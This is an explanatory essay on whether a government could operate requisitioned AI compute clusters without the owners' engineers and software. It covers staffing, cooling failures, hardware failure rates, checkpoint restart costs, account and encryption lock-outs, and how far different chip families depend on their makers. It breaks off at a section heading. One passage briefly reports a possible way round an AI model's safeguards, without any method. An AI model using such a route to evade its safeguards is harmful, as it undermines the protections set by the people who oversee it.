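# Whether Requisitioned AI Compute Can Be Used Without Its Owners' Engineers and Software

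## What requisitioning compute would mean

Requisition is a government's compulsory taking of property, or of its use, normally with compensation. In wartime, governments have requisitioned ships, factories and land. Compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models, is a newer candidate. It consists mostly of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres. A government that seized a data centre would have the building and its machines, but not necessarily the passwords, the software, the trained models or the people who know how the place works. How much it could do without them is in dispute.

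The question of requisitioning compute arises because private companies own most of it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP. The most expensive government machines, the supercomputers Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Existing emergency law would not let a government match the companies' spending. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes that the US government use the 1950 act, which gives the president broad powers over strategic supplies, to obtain GPUs for a public computing service. The government could place priority orders, which companies must accept and fill ahead of those from other customers. But the fund from which Dodge would pay for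 the GPUs can hold no more than $750 million, excluding current appropriations, and the companies are spending nearly 900 times as much in a single year.

The question became a practical one in 2026, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February to invoke the Defense Production Act against the AI company Anthropic, which was resisting the Pentagon's terms for the use of its models (Rozenshtein, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, 2026). In June, President Trump said his team would look into giving the American public an ownership stake in AI companies (Buntz, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, 2026).

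### Clusters, training and inference

A cluster is a set of accelerators joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the word for any compute that functions as a single system, even if it is spread across several places, though AI clusters typically sit in one large data centre because communication over distance is inefficient. As a guide to what officials considered large, an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, had links faster than 100 gigabits a second and stood in a single data centre.

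A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The training program processes large amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to improve its predictions. Under the same executive order, companies were to notify the government of any run above 10²⁶ operations. A cluster just over the reporting line would need about a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, for a run that size if every chip worked at its full rated speed. Real runs take longer because the chips work well below that speed. The accelerators also exchange results continually, so a fault in one part of the cluster can hold up the rest.

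Inference is running a finished model to get answers from it. The weights do not change, and an operator can run many copies side by side, so one failure need not disturb the others. A single answer takes a minute fraction of the computation used in training, but users ask for a great many answers. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, and they cite an estimate by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, of 90 percent for its own workload. At companies building the most advanced models, training historically dominated spending, but inference and continuing research now appear to take a growing share, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. A seized cluster might well be serving paying customers, and a government that used it for something else would be switching those services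 off.

Besides compute, a model needs data, algorithms and the people who put all of these to work, as Sastry and colleagues point out. A government that requisitions a chip deprives its owner of it. But weights, training data and program code are files, so a government that copies them leaves the owner with the originals, and an owner who wipes them from a seized machine loses nothing if another copy exists elsewhere. Taking the machines is therefore a reliable way to deprive someone of compute, but a much less reliable way to acquire a working AI system.

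### Owner, operator and tenant

Some companies, such as Meta, Google and Amazon, are large enough to own the compute they use. Most AI developers rent it, and those outside China rent mainly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. So often one company owns the machines or the building (the owner), another runs the site (the operator) and a third uses the compute (the tenant).

Stargate, the American data-centre venture that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced in 2025, shows how many companies can share these roles. Kimani (2026), in *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub On Cold War Nuclear*, describes Oracle as both the venture's cloud provider and a lessee of the buildings. JPMorgan Chase financed their construction with $38 billion of debt, which it then struggled to sell on to investors. The venture is building the data centres for OpenAI's work. Another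 company may supply the power. At Paducah in Kentucky, the investment firm Brookfield is to build a 1.8-gigawatt data-centre campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant, while the utility NextEra develops the gas plant and batteries to supply it. The planners expect the $100 billion project to create about 600 permanent jobs. A government could hope to keep a staff that small, but a walkout could also leave the site empty.

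"The owner's engineers" can therefore mean several groups with different employers. Site technicians maintain the power and cooling and replace broken parts. Cloud staff hold the administrator passwords and run the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, and the software that controls user access. A laboratory's researchers write the training code and know why the last run failed, but may never have visited the site. An order served on the company that legally owns the machines might not apply to any of these people.

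The companies may also want different things. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, public reporting suggests that Amazon Web Services alerted US officials to a possible way round the safeguards on Fable 5, an Anthropic model, before the government temporarily restricted access to it. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Much about the episode remains classified or contested, but a similar split could arise in a requisition, with the operator cooperating with the government while its tenant objects, or the other way round.

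### What a government might take, and for what

At a minimum, a government could take only the accelerators, network, cooling plant and building, without the people who run them. Its own staff or contractors would then have to restart everything and work out how it had been set up.

The government could instead take a working site with its operators. The technicians and cloud staff would stay in their posts but run the computing jobs the government chose. This may not require legal title, since a priority order for computing services could achieve nearly the same result. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to secure a similar package for the government, a supply of "strategic compute" that includes specialised chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and "technical operators". OpenAI has an interest in the proposal because it sells the models that would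 run on such a reserve. Even so, its inclusion of operators is informative because the company depends on compute for everything it does.

Finally, a government could take over a whole company. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalising AI developers as one of three routes to a national AI project, alongside a new government project and a partnership with private firms. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue for state ownership of those two laboratories if investors abandon them. A government that took over a laboratory would get its weights, code and data, along with the employees who chose to stay. It would not necessarily get any machines, as it would by seizing a working site. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a leading laboratory, writes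 that such companies have each committed to buying billions or tens of billions of dollars of compute. The state would take on those commitments and would still be renting its machines from someone else.

Whether any of these would be worth having depends on the purpose, and four purposes are worth keeping apart.

Stopping the machines requires the least of a new operator, who needs control of the doors and the power supply but hardly any knowledge of AI. It can still restrict the most advanced AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a government-run effort to build artificial general intelligence, raises the possibility that such a project would monopolise the computing resources needed for the most advanced training runs. That would in effect ban outside runs without any nationalisation. The effect is weaker for less advanced AI, because holding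 the largest clusters does little to restrict open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, points out that these models are proliferating while techniques for running models on less hardware improve.

Running an existing model requires its weights and software that loads them and returns answers. Los Alamos National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, has shown that a government site can host a leading commercial model. Lehane describes its researchers running OpenAI's o3 on their Venado supercomputer for national security work. OpenAI was a willing partner, though, so this doesn't show whether Los Alamos could have done the same over the company's objections. Existing models also become outdated. jhallard imagines a dispute in which the Pentagon compels a company to hand over an existing system, which falls behind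 the best commercial ones within a quarter. He accepts that this is fine for some military uses, where reliability matters more than being up to date.

Ordinary scientific computing means simulations of such things as weather, materials or nuclear weapons. Governments would need little outside help with the science, since the United States, China and Russia all have long-standing supercomputing programmes with their own specialists and code. But a seized AI cluster would run many of these simulations more slowly than its headline speed suggests, because they need higher-precision arithmetic and chip designers build accelerators largely for low-precision arithmetic.

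Training a new frontier model, one that matches or beats the most capable in existence, is the most demanding of the four uses because it requires compute, data, algorithms and people all at once. It also has the least complete instructions. According to jhallard, no laboratory has a settled recipe: researchers choose settings without knowing whether they will work, extrapolate from smaller runs and sometimes cannot explain why a large run performs worse than expected. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, skill that people use but have not written down.

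### Three views of the matter

jhallard argues that seizure without cooperation accomplishes little because no order can transfer tacit knowledge. A government can replace a chief executive but cannot make a researcher stay or work hard. In his scenario, the company delivers the altered model the government demanded, but takes twice the usual time. Senior staff then begin to leave, and the government ends up controlling a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier. He invented these details to illustrate how this could happen, so they are not evidence of how many people would actually leave. He also thinks the staff's bargaining power may shrink as laboratories automate their own research.

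A view more optimistic for the government starts from the scarcity of chips. Sastry and colleagues stress that a handful of firms dominate the main steps in making them and that supply responds slowly to demand, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. They were arguing for regulating compute, not seizing it, but the same reasoning extends to seizure, since whoever holds the chips has the part that is hardest to get and another skilled team can bring the rest. Even jhallard accepts much of this. He writes that a competing laboratory would know immediately how to integrate new GPUs, and that existing capacity could change hands in weeks, while new chip orders take months or years. This assumes that the receiving laboratory can get the site working, and the two views differ on how hard that is.

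One view is that governments seldom end up with bare hardware, because in practice they take over working organisations. The Cairo Review essay treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a range of measures. It forecasts that Washington will begin with reporting duties, go on to conditions on training runs and releases, and later direct some of the laboratories' capacity towards its own work. Outright nationalisation would be a serious option only if all this failed or a crisis intervened. An abrupt takeover would also raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. This forecast concerns the American and Chinese governments dealing with companies on their own soil. It fits less well where a foreign company owns the machines, a situation that Sastry and colleagues regard as open to political interference. A foreign owner that saw a seizure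 coming could bring its staff home and cut off remote access, leaving the government with only the bare hardware.

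## Keeping a seized data centre running

If the staff went home and left every machine switched on, the site would keep drawing power and pumping coolant until something broke that its automatic systems could not handle. A power or cooling failure can stop a whole hall within hours, while broken chips and cables take days to add up. A lack of parts or manufacturers' support may take weeks to matter.

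### The people on site

A finished data centre needs few people. Companies told JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, that a typical site of 250,000 square feet may have about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. Projections for much larger AI campuses are in the hundreds. Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* gives projections of 200 permanent jobs for Google's 500-megawatt campus in Kansas City and about 800 for Microsoft's two new data centres in Wisconsin. The Google figure works out at 0.4 jobs per megawatt, close to the 0.33 planned for Paducah. Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, gives a higher figure of more than a thousand people at the typical AI site as it grows, but he is an Oracle executive making the case for such sites to their neighbours, and he includes security guards and the staff who order parts.

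Covering one post round the clock takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, so a staff of 50 has about a dozen people on site at any time. Facilities engineers look after the chillers, generators and backup batteries, and technicians look after the servers. Little of this work is specific to AI, and a government could in principle find replacements at other data centres. Contract workers may be the easiest to keep, since their employer could bill a new client for the same work.

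### The first hours: power and cooling

Electricity often comes from a utility that has no part in running the data centre. Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, is on the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid. In his notes on the cluster, Lockwood traces almost all of its power to a large gas plant nearby. The power system needs little attention while the utility supplies electricity, and diesel generators start up if the supply fails. WHRO (2024), a Virginia public broadcaster, reported from JLARC's study that data centres have dozens of these generators, which rarely run for long. Someone would have to arrange fuel only in a long blackout.

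The machines can also disturb the grid. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when tens of thousands of GPUs pause or start together, the site's power demand can drop or jump by tens of megawatts in an instant. An inexperienced crew that carelessly starts and stops full-size jobs would soon draw complaints from the utility.

A cooling failure leaves much less time to respond. Older halls blow cold air through the racks, but the densest AI machines need liquid, which pumps push through metal plates on the chips. Analysts at the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, call the worst-case interval between a loss of cooling and the interruption of computing the ride-through time. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, note that it is usually much shorter for liquid systems than for air-cooled ones. A survey presentation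 by the Uptime Institute (2023) put the tolerance of data centres, most of them air-cooled, at minutes. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) puts it at seconds for dense AI systems. The company sells cooling equipment and has reason to stress the danger, but it also explains that spare pumps normally take over.

If cooling fails, neither the original staff nor their replacements can respond within seconds. The chips' survival depends on spare pumps and automatic shutdown, which remain when the original staff leave. People are needed in the hours afterwards to find the fault and restart the plant.

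On 30 August 2023, a dip in the utility's voltage at 08:41 UTC tripped all five chillers in operation at Microsoft's data centre campus in Sydney, and only one of the two standby units worked. According to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, the staff on site followed the written emergency procedure but could not bring the chillers back. Information Age reported that at 11:34, just under three hours after the dip, temperature warnings triggered a shutdown of selected equipment to protect the data and hardware. Data Center Dynamics put the length of the outage at 46 hours. Microsoft concluded that three people were too few to restart the chillers in time on a campus of that size, and temporarily raised the night team to seven.

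These were Microsoft's own staff and they had its manual, while a requisitioning crew would at best have the manual. But Microsoft's remedy was to add four people, which suggests that the site lacked staff more than rare expertise. A government would be much better placed if it kept even a handful of the old facilities engineers.

Keeping the right few staff is harder with liquid cooling, because two teams share the work. *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance* (Davis, 2026) describes a division now common at large sites, where the building's staff run the big pump units and the server staff maintain the pipes inside the racks. Elsewhere, each rack has its own small pump unit, which the server maker guarantees and the server staff maintain. The teams typically negotiate the division of work anew for each project. Since they may have different employers, a government could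 keep the staff for one half of a coolant loop and lose the staff for the other.

People who can maintain liquid cooling are getting easier to find, because operators are settling on a coolant of 75 percent water and 25 percent propylene glycol, which building engineers already know from ordinary chilled-water systems. Without maintenance, coolant degrades and filters clog, but these problems develop slowly compared with a pump failure. Large pump units usually have one or two spares, but the pipes may have none. AI training can tolerate losing individual machines, so designers can avoid duplicating the coolant paths (Uptime Institute, 2025).

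### The following days: chips and cables

Chips, memory and network links often fail in a large cluster. In 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 186 minutes, and attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Useful training still took up more than 90 percent of the time, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times because automation handled the rest. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 97 percent useful time for ByteDance over three months on 9,600 GPUs, during which the company's software detected 38,236 explicit failures, more than 400 a day.

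On this evidence, a new crew could leave most of the work to the software. The evidence doesn't apply to a site whose owner has withdrawn that software, and the software can't handle some faults even where it is available. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Automation handled most of them well. The exceptions were numerical faults, including chips that return wrong results without reporting any error. Meta traced 37 such interruptions to seven machines, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case the only symptom was that 32 consecutive weights, out of two trillion, had suddenly grown enormous. Diagnosing that fault took people who knew the model as well as the hardware.

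A new crew would also not know which machines were unreliable. Operators of a cluster with thousands of GPUs found that machines which had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and they left such machines out of large runs (*BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, 2025). The infrastructure company Lablup (2026), in *From Detection to Recovery*, describes a 63-machine, 504-GPU cluster in 2025 where three machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions from the main training job. Operators often kept a suspect machine out by running a small job on it, so that the scheduler treated it as busy. A new crew that cancelled those small jobs to free up capacity would put the suspect machines back into service.

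Without repairs, the cluster would shrink only slowly. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78 percent of interruptions to hardware, and at the rate they report, 1,000 servers would have about 1.8 hardware interruptions a day. If each one permanently disabled a different server, the cluster would lose around 5 percent of its servers in a month. The real loss would be smaller, because a reboot clears many faults and the same machines tend to fail repeatedly. For a training run, the time each restart takes matters far more than this loss.

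### What slow restarts cost a training run

A single failure usually stops a large run, which then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Saving takes time, so an operator has to choose how often to do it. With d for the time to save a checkpoint, t for the interval between checkpoints, M for the mean time between failures and R for the time to restart, the share of time lost is roughly

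d/t + t/(2M) + R/M

The first term is the time spent saving checkpoints. The second is the time spent repeating work lost since the last checkpoint, which averages half an interval per failure. The third is the time spent restarting. Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the Young/Daly formula, t = √(2dM).

Llama 3's failure rate gives a mean time between failures, M, of 186 minutes. If saving takes one minute, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take up about 10 percent of running time. A five-minute restart after each failure adds 3 points, for a total of 13 percent. If each restart takes an hour, perhaps because someone has to find the faulty machine by hand, the total is 43 percent.

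*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the paper on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives an equivalent formula, which the model's developers used to set their interval at 48 minutes. Lablup's much smaller cluster failed once every 56.2 hours on average and took 18 seconds to save, so its best interval was 45 minutes. Its operators saved every 133 minutes for most of the run and lost only 2.2 percent of the time, not counting restarts. A new operator could therefore get the interval badly wrong on a cluster of that size and lose little time.

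Restarts were still slow there. Reloading the checkpoint and data took a median of 31 minutes. The median downtime was 3.3 hours when staff restarted the job by hand and 1.9 hours when software retried until it worked, but there were 17 manual recoveries and only four automatic ones, so the gap may be partly luck. The longest manual recoveries are more informative. They took up to 53 hours and came from faults at night or on weekends, when nobody could respond at once.

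With one failure every 56 hours, a cluster can absorb a delay of 3.3 hours. With one every 186 minutes it cannot, and here the approximation also breaks down. It gives a loss of 117 percent. The sum is accurate only when restarts are short compared with M, because it treats the machines as though they could go on failing at the full rate while the job is down. If failures happen only while the job is running, the useful share is (1 − d/t − t/(2M)) × M/(M + R). The two versions agree for quick restarts and part company for slow ones:

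| Time to restart | Lost, simple sum | Lost, if failures happen only during running |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 13% | 13% |
| 60 minutes | 43% | 32% |
| 198 minutes (Lablup's manual median) | 117% | 57% |

So the corrected loss for an hour's restart is closer to a third than to two fifths. Both versions of the formula assume that failures come at random, but Lablup found that they did not. Some runs ended shortly after a checkpoint, when operators chose to stop them, and others failed unexpectedly two or three hours into a checkpoint interval. The formula also leaves out faults that slow a run without stopping it. *MCCL* (2026) cites a finding that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and faulty hardware can slow a run for much longer. Lablup's operators had no per-step speed measurements, so they noticed slow machines only when one run went more slowly than another,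 and a new crew would have no earlier runs to compare.

Larger clusters fail more often. *MCCL* repeats an estimate that the first network link on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail within half an hour, even if links lasted five years on average. Scaling up Llama 3's failure rate to that size also gives a failure every half hour. Salpekar and colleagues found that Meta's systems failed every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Restarting took up to ten minutes even after much engineering, which left only 8 minutes in 18, or 44 percent, for training. The true share would be lower, because this figure leaves out the work repeated after each failure.

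To shorten these stalls, Meta divided the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs that train on different data and regularly combine their results. When a machine fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. In tests with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to three minutes and raised useful time to 80 percent. The method is public, but it depends on communication software that Meta wrote for it, so a new operator would need that software or people who could write something like it.

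A less skilled crew would do better running several smaller jobs than one large one. Suppose the crew needs an hour to restart a run after a failure and a minute to save its progress. By the corrected formula, one run across 100,000 GPUs with a failure every 18 minutes would do useful work about 15 percent of the time. Four separate runs of 25,000 GPUs would each fail every 72 minutes and do useful work about 45 percent of the time. The government would get about three times as much computation from the same chips, but in four medium-sized runs instead of one very large one.

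Inference loses much less to failures than training does, because each failure takes out only one copy of the model. There is no progress to lose, and a restarted copy only has to load its weights again. If 1,000 servers have 2.3 interruptions a day and a slow crew takes a week to return each server to service, about 16 of them, or 1.6 percent, are idle at any time. A large model may need eight servers for each copy, and the loss could then reach 13 percent if the crew left the other seven idle. The crew could avoid this by regrouping the healthy servers. A failure of power or cooling across the whole hall would still stop inference, and users would notice it sooner than a research team waiting weeks for a training run. A hall built for training, with a single set of coolant pipes, is therefore a worse place to run a service that people depend on.

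### The following weeks: parts, licences and support

A cluster whose machines keep failing needs spares. Lablup's cluster had three spare machines for a 60-machine job. The team that trained the open model K2 on 480 GPUs had hardware trouble almost every week and kept four spares for its 60 machines (*LLM360 K2*, 2025). At that ratio, a 16,000-GPU cluster would have more than a hundred spare machines, enough to cover several weeks of the losses worked out above. Other parts may run out sooner. The Uptime Institute's 2023 survey found that supply problems were delaying replacements, above all for cooling units.

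The parts that fail most often differ between sites, so it is hard to know which spares to stock. GPU memory was the largest single cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, at 23 percent, and Lablup cites ByteDance figures in which memory errors made up 39 percent of failures. In Lablup's own cluster, the most common fault was in the links between GPUs within a machine. Network faults were the most common hardware failure in the 428 failed training jobs that *L4* (2025) analyses. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware on Delta, an academic system with 1,168 GPUs. These sources cover different chips and do not all count the same things, but a general list of spares would still be a poor guide for a new operator, and the site's own repair log would be very useful.

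Manufacturers' advice can also mislead. Nvidia tells operators that they can ignore memory errors that the GPU corrects itself. One of Lablup's GPUs corrected more and more of these errors over 55 days without reporting a failure. The server then stopped recognising the GPU, and the team had to replace it.

Manufacturers do some of the daily work. Five organisations ran Lablup's cluster together: a telecoms company, the developer of the model, Lablup, Nvidia and the storage supplier VAST Data. When they scaled the job up to 60 machines, it took more than eight hours to start, although small tests had shown no problem. Each team's own measurements looked normal, and the teams found the cause only when they compared records. The machines were together overloading the storage system with small requests, and the teams' fixes cut the start-up to under eight minutes. If one of the five had withdrawn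 its staff, the others might well have been unable to solve the problem.

A support contract also covers software licences. After one hardware replacement at Lablup's site, nobody renewed the GPU licences, and the repaired machines could not rejoin the cluster. The job needed 60 machines at once, so every restart failed for hours until the team fixed the problem. The team later moved to a licence that any machine could use. After a seizure, an owner or supplier could deliberately cause the same failure by letting licences lapse, without touching the hardware.

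The hardware also depends on firmware, the software built into it. New training machines need frequent bug fixes, security patches and driver updates, as *TrainMover* (2024) points out, and such maintenance interrupted Llama 3's training run at least once a day. Some patches are urgent. Salpekar and colleagues traced a growing number of Meta's drive failures to a firmware bug that stopped the drives from accepting new data. A crew cut off from the manufacturer could skip updates for a while and gain some running time, but it could not fix a fault like that one and would have to replace drives until the spares ran out. This problem would be worst for a government on bad terms with the country where its chips were designed.

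### Starting a cluster from cold

All of this assumes that the cluster is running when the government takes it. If the owner has shut it down, or the government wants to move it, the best guide to the delay is how long new clusters take to enter service.

Colossus 1 is an example of a fast build. According to Nvidia, it and xAI built the facility and the computer in 122 days, and training started 19 days after the first rack arrived. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports that xAI took over a disused industrial building, used standard blocks of servers, cooling and network, and doubled the cluster to about 200,000 GPUs in roughly another 92 days. These are the companies' own figures, and "start of training" may mean a first job on part of the machine. The speed also depended on Nvidia's help with the build, and Lockwood notes that it is unclear how much the server makers did.

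Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated on a podcast that a machine of this kind would normally take three years to plan and, once the equipment arrives, a year to get working. HotHardware's *Anthropic Leases SpaceXAI's 220,000 NVIDIA GPU Colossus Cluster in Surprise Partnership* quotes his remarks. Huang was praising a large customer, so he had reason to make the usual pace sound slow. His figure of a year is not a measurement, but it gives some idea of how much longer than 19 days an ordinary team might take.

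New machines are also less reliable at first. The Salamandra language models began training on a cluster that had not yet entered regular service, which raised the odds of faulty GPUs and required extra maintenance and tests. After each interruption, the team had to queue a new job by hand (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025). Software needs adjusting too. On Lablup's cluster, training throughput fell by more than a fifth when the developers went from 16 machines to 60, and they had to adjust how the job was divided to restore it.

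A seized cluster has already been through this process, so its weakest parts have failed and been removed, and its network works. Restarting it in place should therefore take much less than the year Huang describes, provided that its settings survive. Moving it would lose much of that advantage, because technicians would have to drain and reconnect the coolant lines and lay the network again. If no suitable hall were available, one would have to be built first, which George Mason University (2026) estimates takes 12 to 18 months.

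## Gaining access and replacing the owner's software

A crew that can keep the power and cooling running still has to log in and work through several layers of software before it can run a job. An owner's refusal to help matters most at the lowest layers, where the crew needs someone else's accounts and keys. For the higher layers, a new operator of Nvidia machines can download most of what it needs for free. The operator would lose speed, settings and records, but it could still run jobs. Google's and Amazon's chips are harder to take over because those companies also write much of the software that starts them.

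### Accounts and the management network

Each administrator of a large cluster logs in with a personal account, usually with a physical security key as well, and a central identity service checks both. That service may run in another city, so an owner can withdraw every administrator's access within minutes without sending anyone to the site. Jobs already in progress would mostly continue, but nobody in the building could start a new one or change a setting.

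The government could cut the site's outside connection on arrival to stop the owner's staff from logging in remotely and erasing things. But the cluster would then lose any outside services it relies on to check identities, hand out encryption keys and supply approved software. Servers also identify themselves to one another with digital certificates, and these expire. The standard installer for Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing groups of servers, issues certificates that last a year, and security-minded companies often choose much shorter periods. A cluster cut off from the service that renews its certificates could run normally for weeks and then stop with no fault in the hardware, much as Lablup's training job stopped when its GPU licences lapsed.

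The damage depends on how self-contained the site is. A laboratory that built one big cluster for its own use may keep most of these services in the same building. A cloud company runs dozens of data centres from common control systems, so if a government seized one, much of the control software would probably be running somewhere else.

Each server also contains a small second computer called a baseboard management controller. It stays on when the server is off, and administrators use it to switch the server on, read its temperatures and install software remotely. Operators normally put these controllers on a separate management network with its own accounts. Anyone with those accounts can reinstall the software on thousands of servers from one place. A crew without them has to work on the servers one at a time, and needs the manufacturer's help with any that are locked.

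A cluster of 220,000 GPUs, at eight to a server, has 27,500 servers. If each server needed 15 minutes of work, the job would take about 6,900 hours, or three and a half weeks for 50 technicians working 40 hours a week. The work is repetitive, so a government could speed it up by sending more people. Extra technicians would make little difference to the locked machines, though, if the manufacturer declined to help.

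The network switches have their own accounts, and their settings determine the route each message takes and what happens when a link is congested. A crew with the manufacturer's support can reset a switch and reconfigure it from the manual. The manual doesn't include the building's cabling plan, but software can reconstruct most of it by recording which device responds on each port. Tuning the network for training takes longer, because the right settings depend on the jobs and people find them largely by trial and error.

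### Encrypted storage

Large operators routinely encrypt their drives, which makes the contents unreadable without a key. The key may be stored in a security chip inside the server, in a key service elsewhere, or partly in each. If the owner has set up the encryption properly, a government shouldn't expect to read the drives without the owner's cooperation, however much computing power it has seized. The owner can also destroy the key in seconds without harming the drive, as companies routinely do when they retire old equipment.

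The government would then lose whatever the drives held. That might include the owner's models and training data, as well as the repair log, the network settings, the scripts that launch jobs and the list of unreliable machines. The drives would still work, so a new operator could erase and reuse them. Encryption therefore does little to stop anyone else from computing with the machines.

Disk encryption does make the owner's installation hard to keep running. The drives in a running server are already unlocked, but the server may need to fetch its key again after a restart. If the owner has shut down the key service, or the crew has disconnected it, the server can't start from its old disk. Rebooting is a common fix for many faults, so the crew would lose servers while trying to repair them. If interruptions came as often as in Meta's large training job and each one led to a reboot, a site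 with 27,500 servers would lose about 63 a day, or 7 percent in a month. The crew would do better to wipe the whole cluster early, since a single job would not run easily across a mix of old and new systems.

Some locks can prevent a machine from computing at all. An owner can configure servers to start only operating systems that carry a particular digital signature. With ordinary servers, a lawful new owner could ask the manufacturer for help. Google and Amazon design their own servers and security hardware (Titan at Google, Nitro at Amazon), so the new owner would have to ask the company whose data centre was requisitioned.

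Nvidia also restricts its GPUs to firmware it has signed. A new operator can meet this requirement with the signed firmware included in Nvidia's public drivers, but only Nvidia can repair that firmware.

### From an empty server to a running job

Once the crew can install software, an Nvidia cluster will be familiar to them. Nearly all large clusters run Linux, which is free. Nvidia's drivers are also free to download, as are CUDA, which programs use to run on its GPUs, and the library that passes results between GPUs. Nvidia keeps some of the source code private. A government on bad terms with the United States might lose access to new versions, but copies of existing versions are all over the world.

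Tools that install Linux over a network can handle thousands of servers at once, so installation is quick, but testing takes longer. The driver, the network cards' firmware, the communication library and the training program all have to be versions that work together, and the owner's staff will have settled on a tested set. A new crew would start from the combinations that Nvidia publishes and correct them as faults appeared. A clean installation would also erase small improvements that nobody had written down. The crew would have to work out again any lost fix like the one for the slow start-up on Lablup's cluster.

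Replacing the scheduler should be easy. Slurm and Kubernetes are both open source, and many of the world's supercomputers use Slurm. Staff from a national laboratory could probably set up Slurm from experience. The government would lose the owner's list of users, queues and priorities, but it would want to replace most of that.

vLLM and SGLang are public inference programs that load a model's weights and answer requests. Companies use both to serve paying customers, so giving up an owner's private software may be only a modest loss. Once a server worked, a competent team could have an open-weight model answering questions on it the same day. The team could then add servers about as fast as it could copy the weights to them.

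Training a model takes more software than running one. PyTorch is the usual framework for writing training programs, and Nvidia's Megatron-LM divides a large model among many GPUs. Both are public, and a skilled team could train a large model with them, but the team wouldn't have the owner's private improvements, such as the communication software behind Meta's method of keeping 100,000 GPUs busy despite failures. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Meta and Google typically use 40 percent or more of their chips' theoretical computing power. If a new operator managed only 20 percent with public software, that would have the same effect as losing half the chips.

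### Chips that depend on their owner's software

This route from an empty server to a running job exists because so many organisations use Nvidia's chips. Google, by contrast, has kept most of its TPUs in its own data centres and rented out access to them, and Amazon has done much the same with Trainium.

| | Nvidia GPUs | Google TPUs | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | Thousands of companies, universities and governments | Mainly Google | Mainly Amazon |
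| Public software | Drivers, CUDA and almost every training and serving program | The JAX framework and XLA compiler, both open source, and a low-level library without source code | The Neuron development kit, part of it open source |
| What the chip's designer keeps | Firmware signing and some source code | The systems that start machines, connect chips and assign them to jobs | The Nitro system, which controls each server's start-up, network and storage |
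| After a complete wipe | An experienced Nvidia team can reinstall | Google publishes no installer for its control systems | Amazon publishes no installer for its control systems |

Wiping a cluster is therefore a way to recover an Nvidia site, but at a Google or Amazon site it could destroy the only copy of the control software that the government could get. In Google's fourth-generation TPU system, for example, copper cables join 64 chips in a rack, and optical switches join the racks into a machine of up to 4,096 chips. Google's software sets those switches for each job and routes around broken chips. Without it, a new operator might, at best, get the racks working separately.

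People outside Google and Amazon know how to program these chips. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs among the hardware it uses to train and run Claude. But Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as a customer, and the owners start and maintain the machines. Its engineers could probably write a training program for a seized TPU cluster, but working as a customer wouldn't have taught them how to start the cluster from nothing. This dependence on the owners should lessen if Google supplies more TPUs to sites that other companies run.

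For now, a government that wanted to use a Google or Amazon site would need either the owner's staff or a working copy of its control systems. Without either, it could switch the site off but probably couldn't do much else with the accelerators.

### DeepSeek's attempt to change chips

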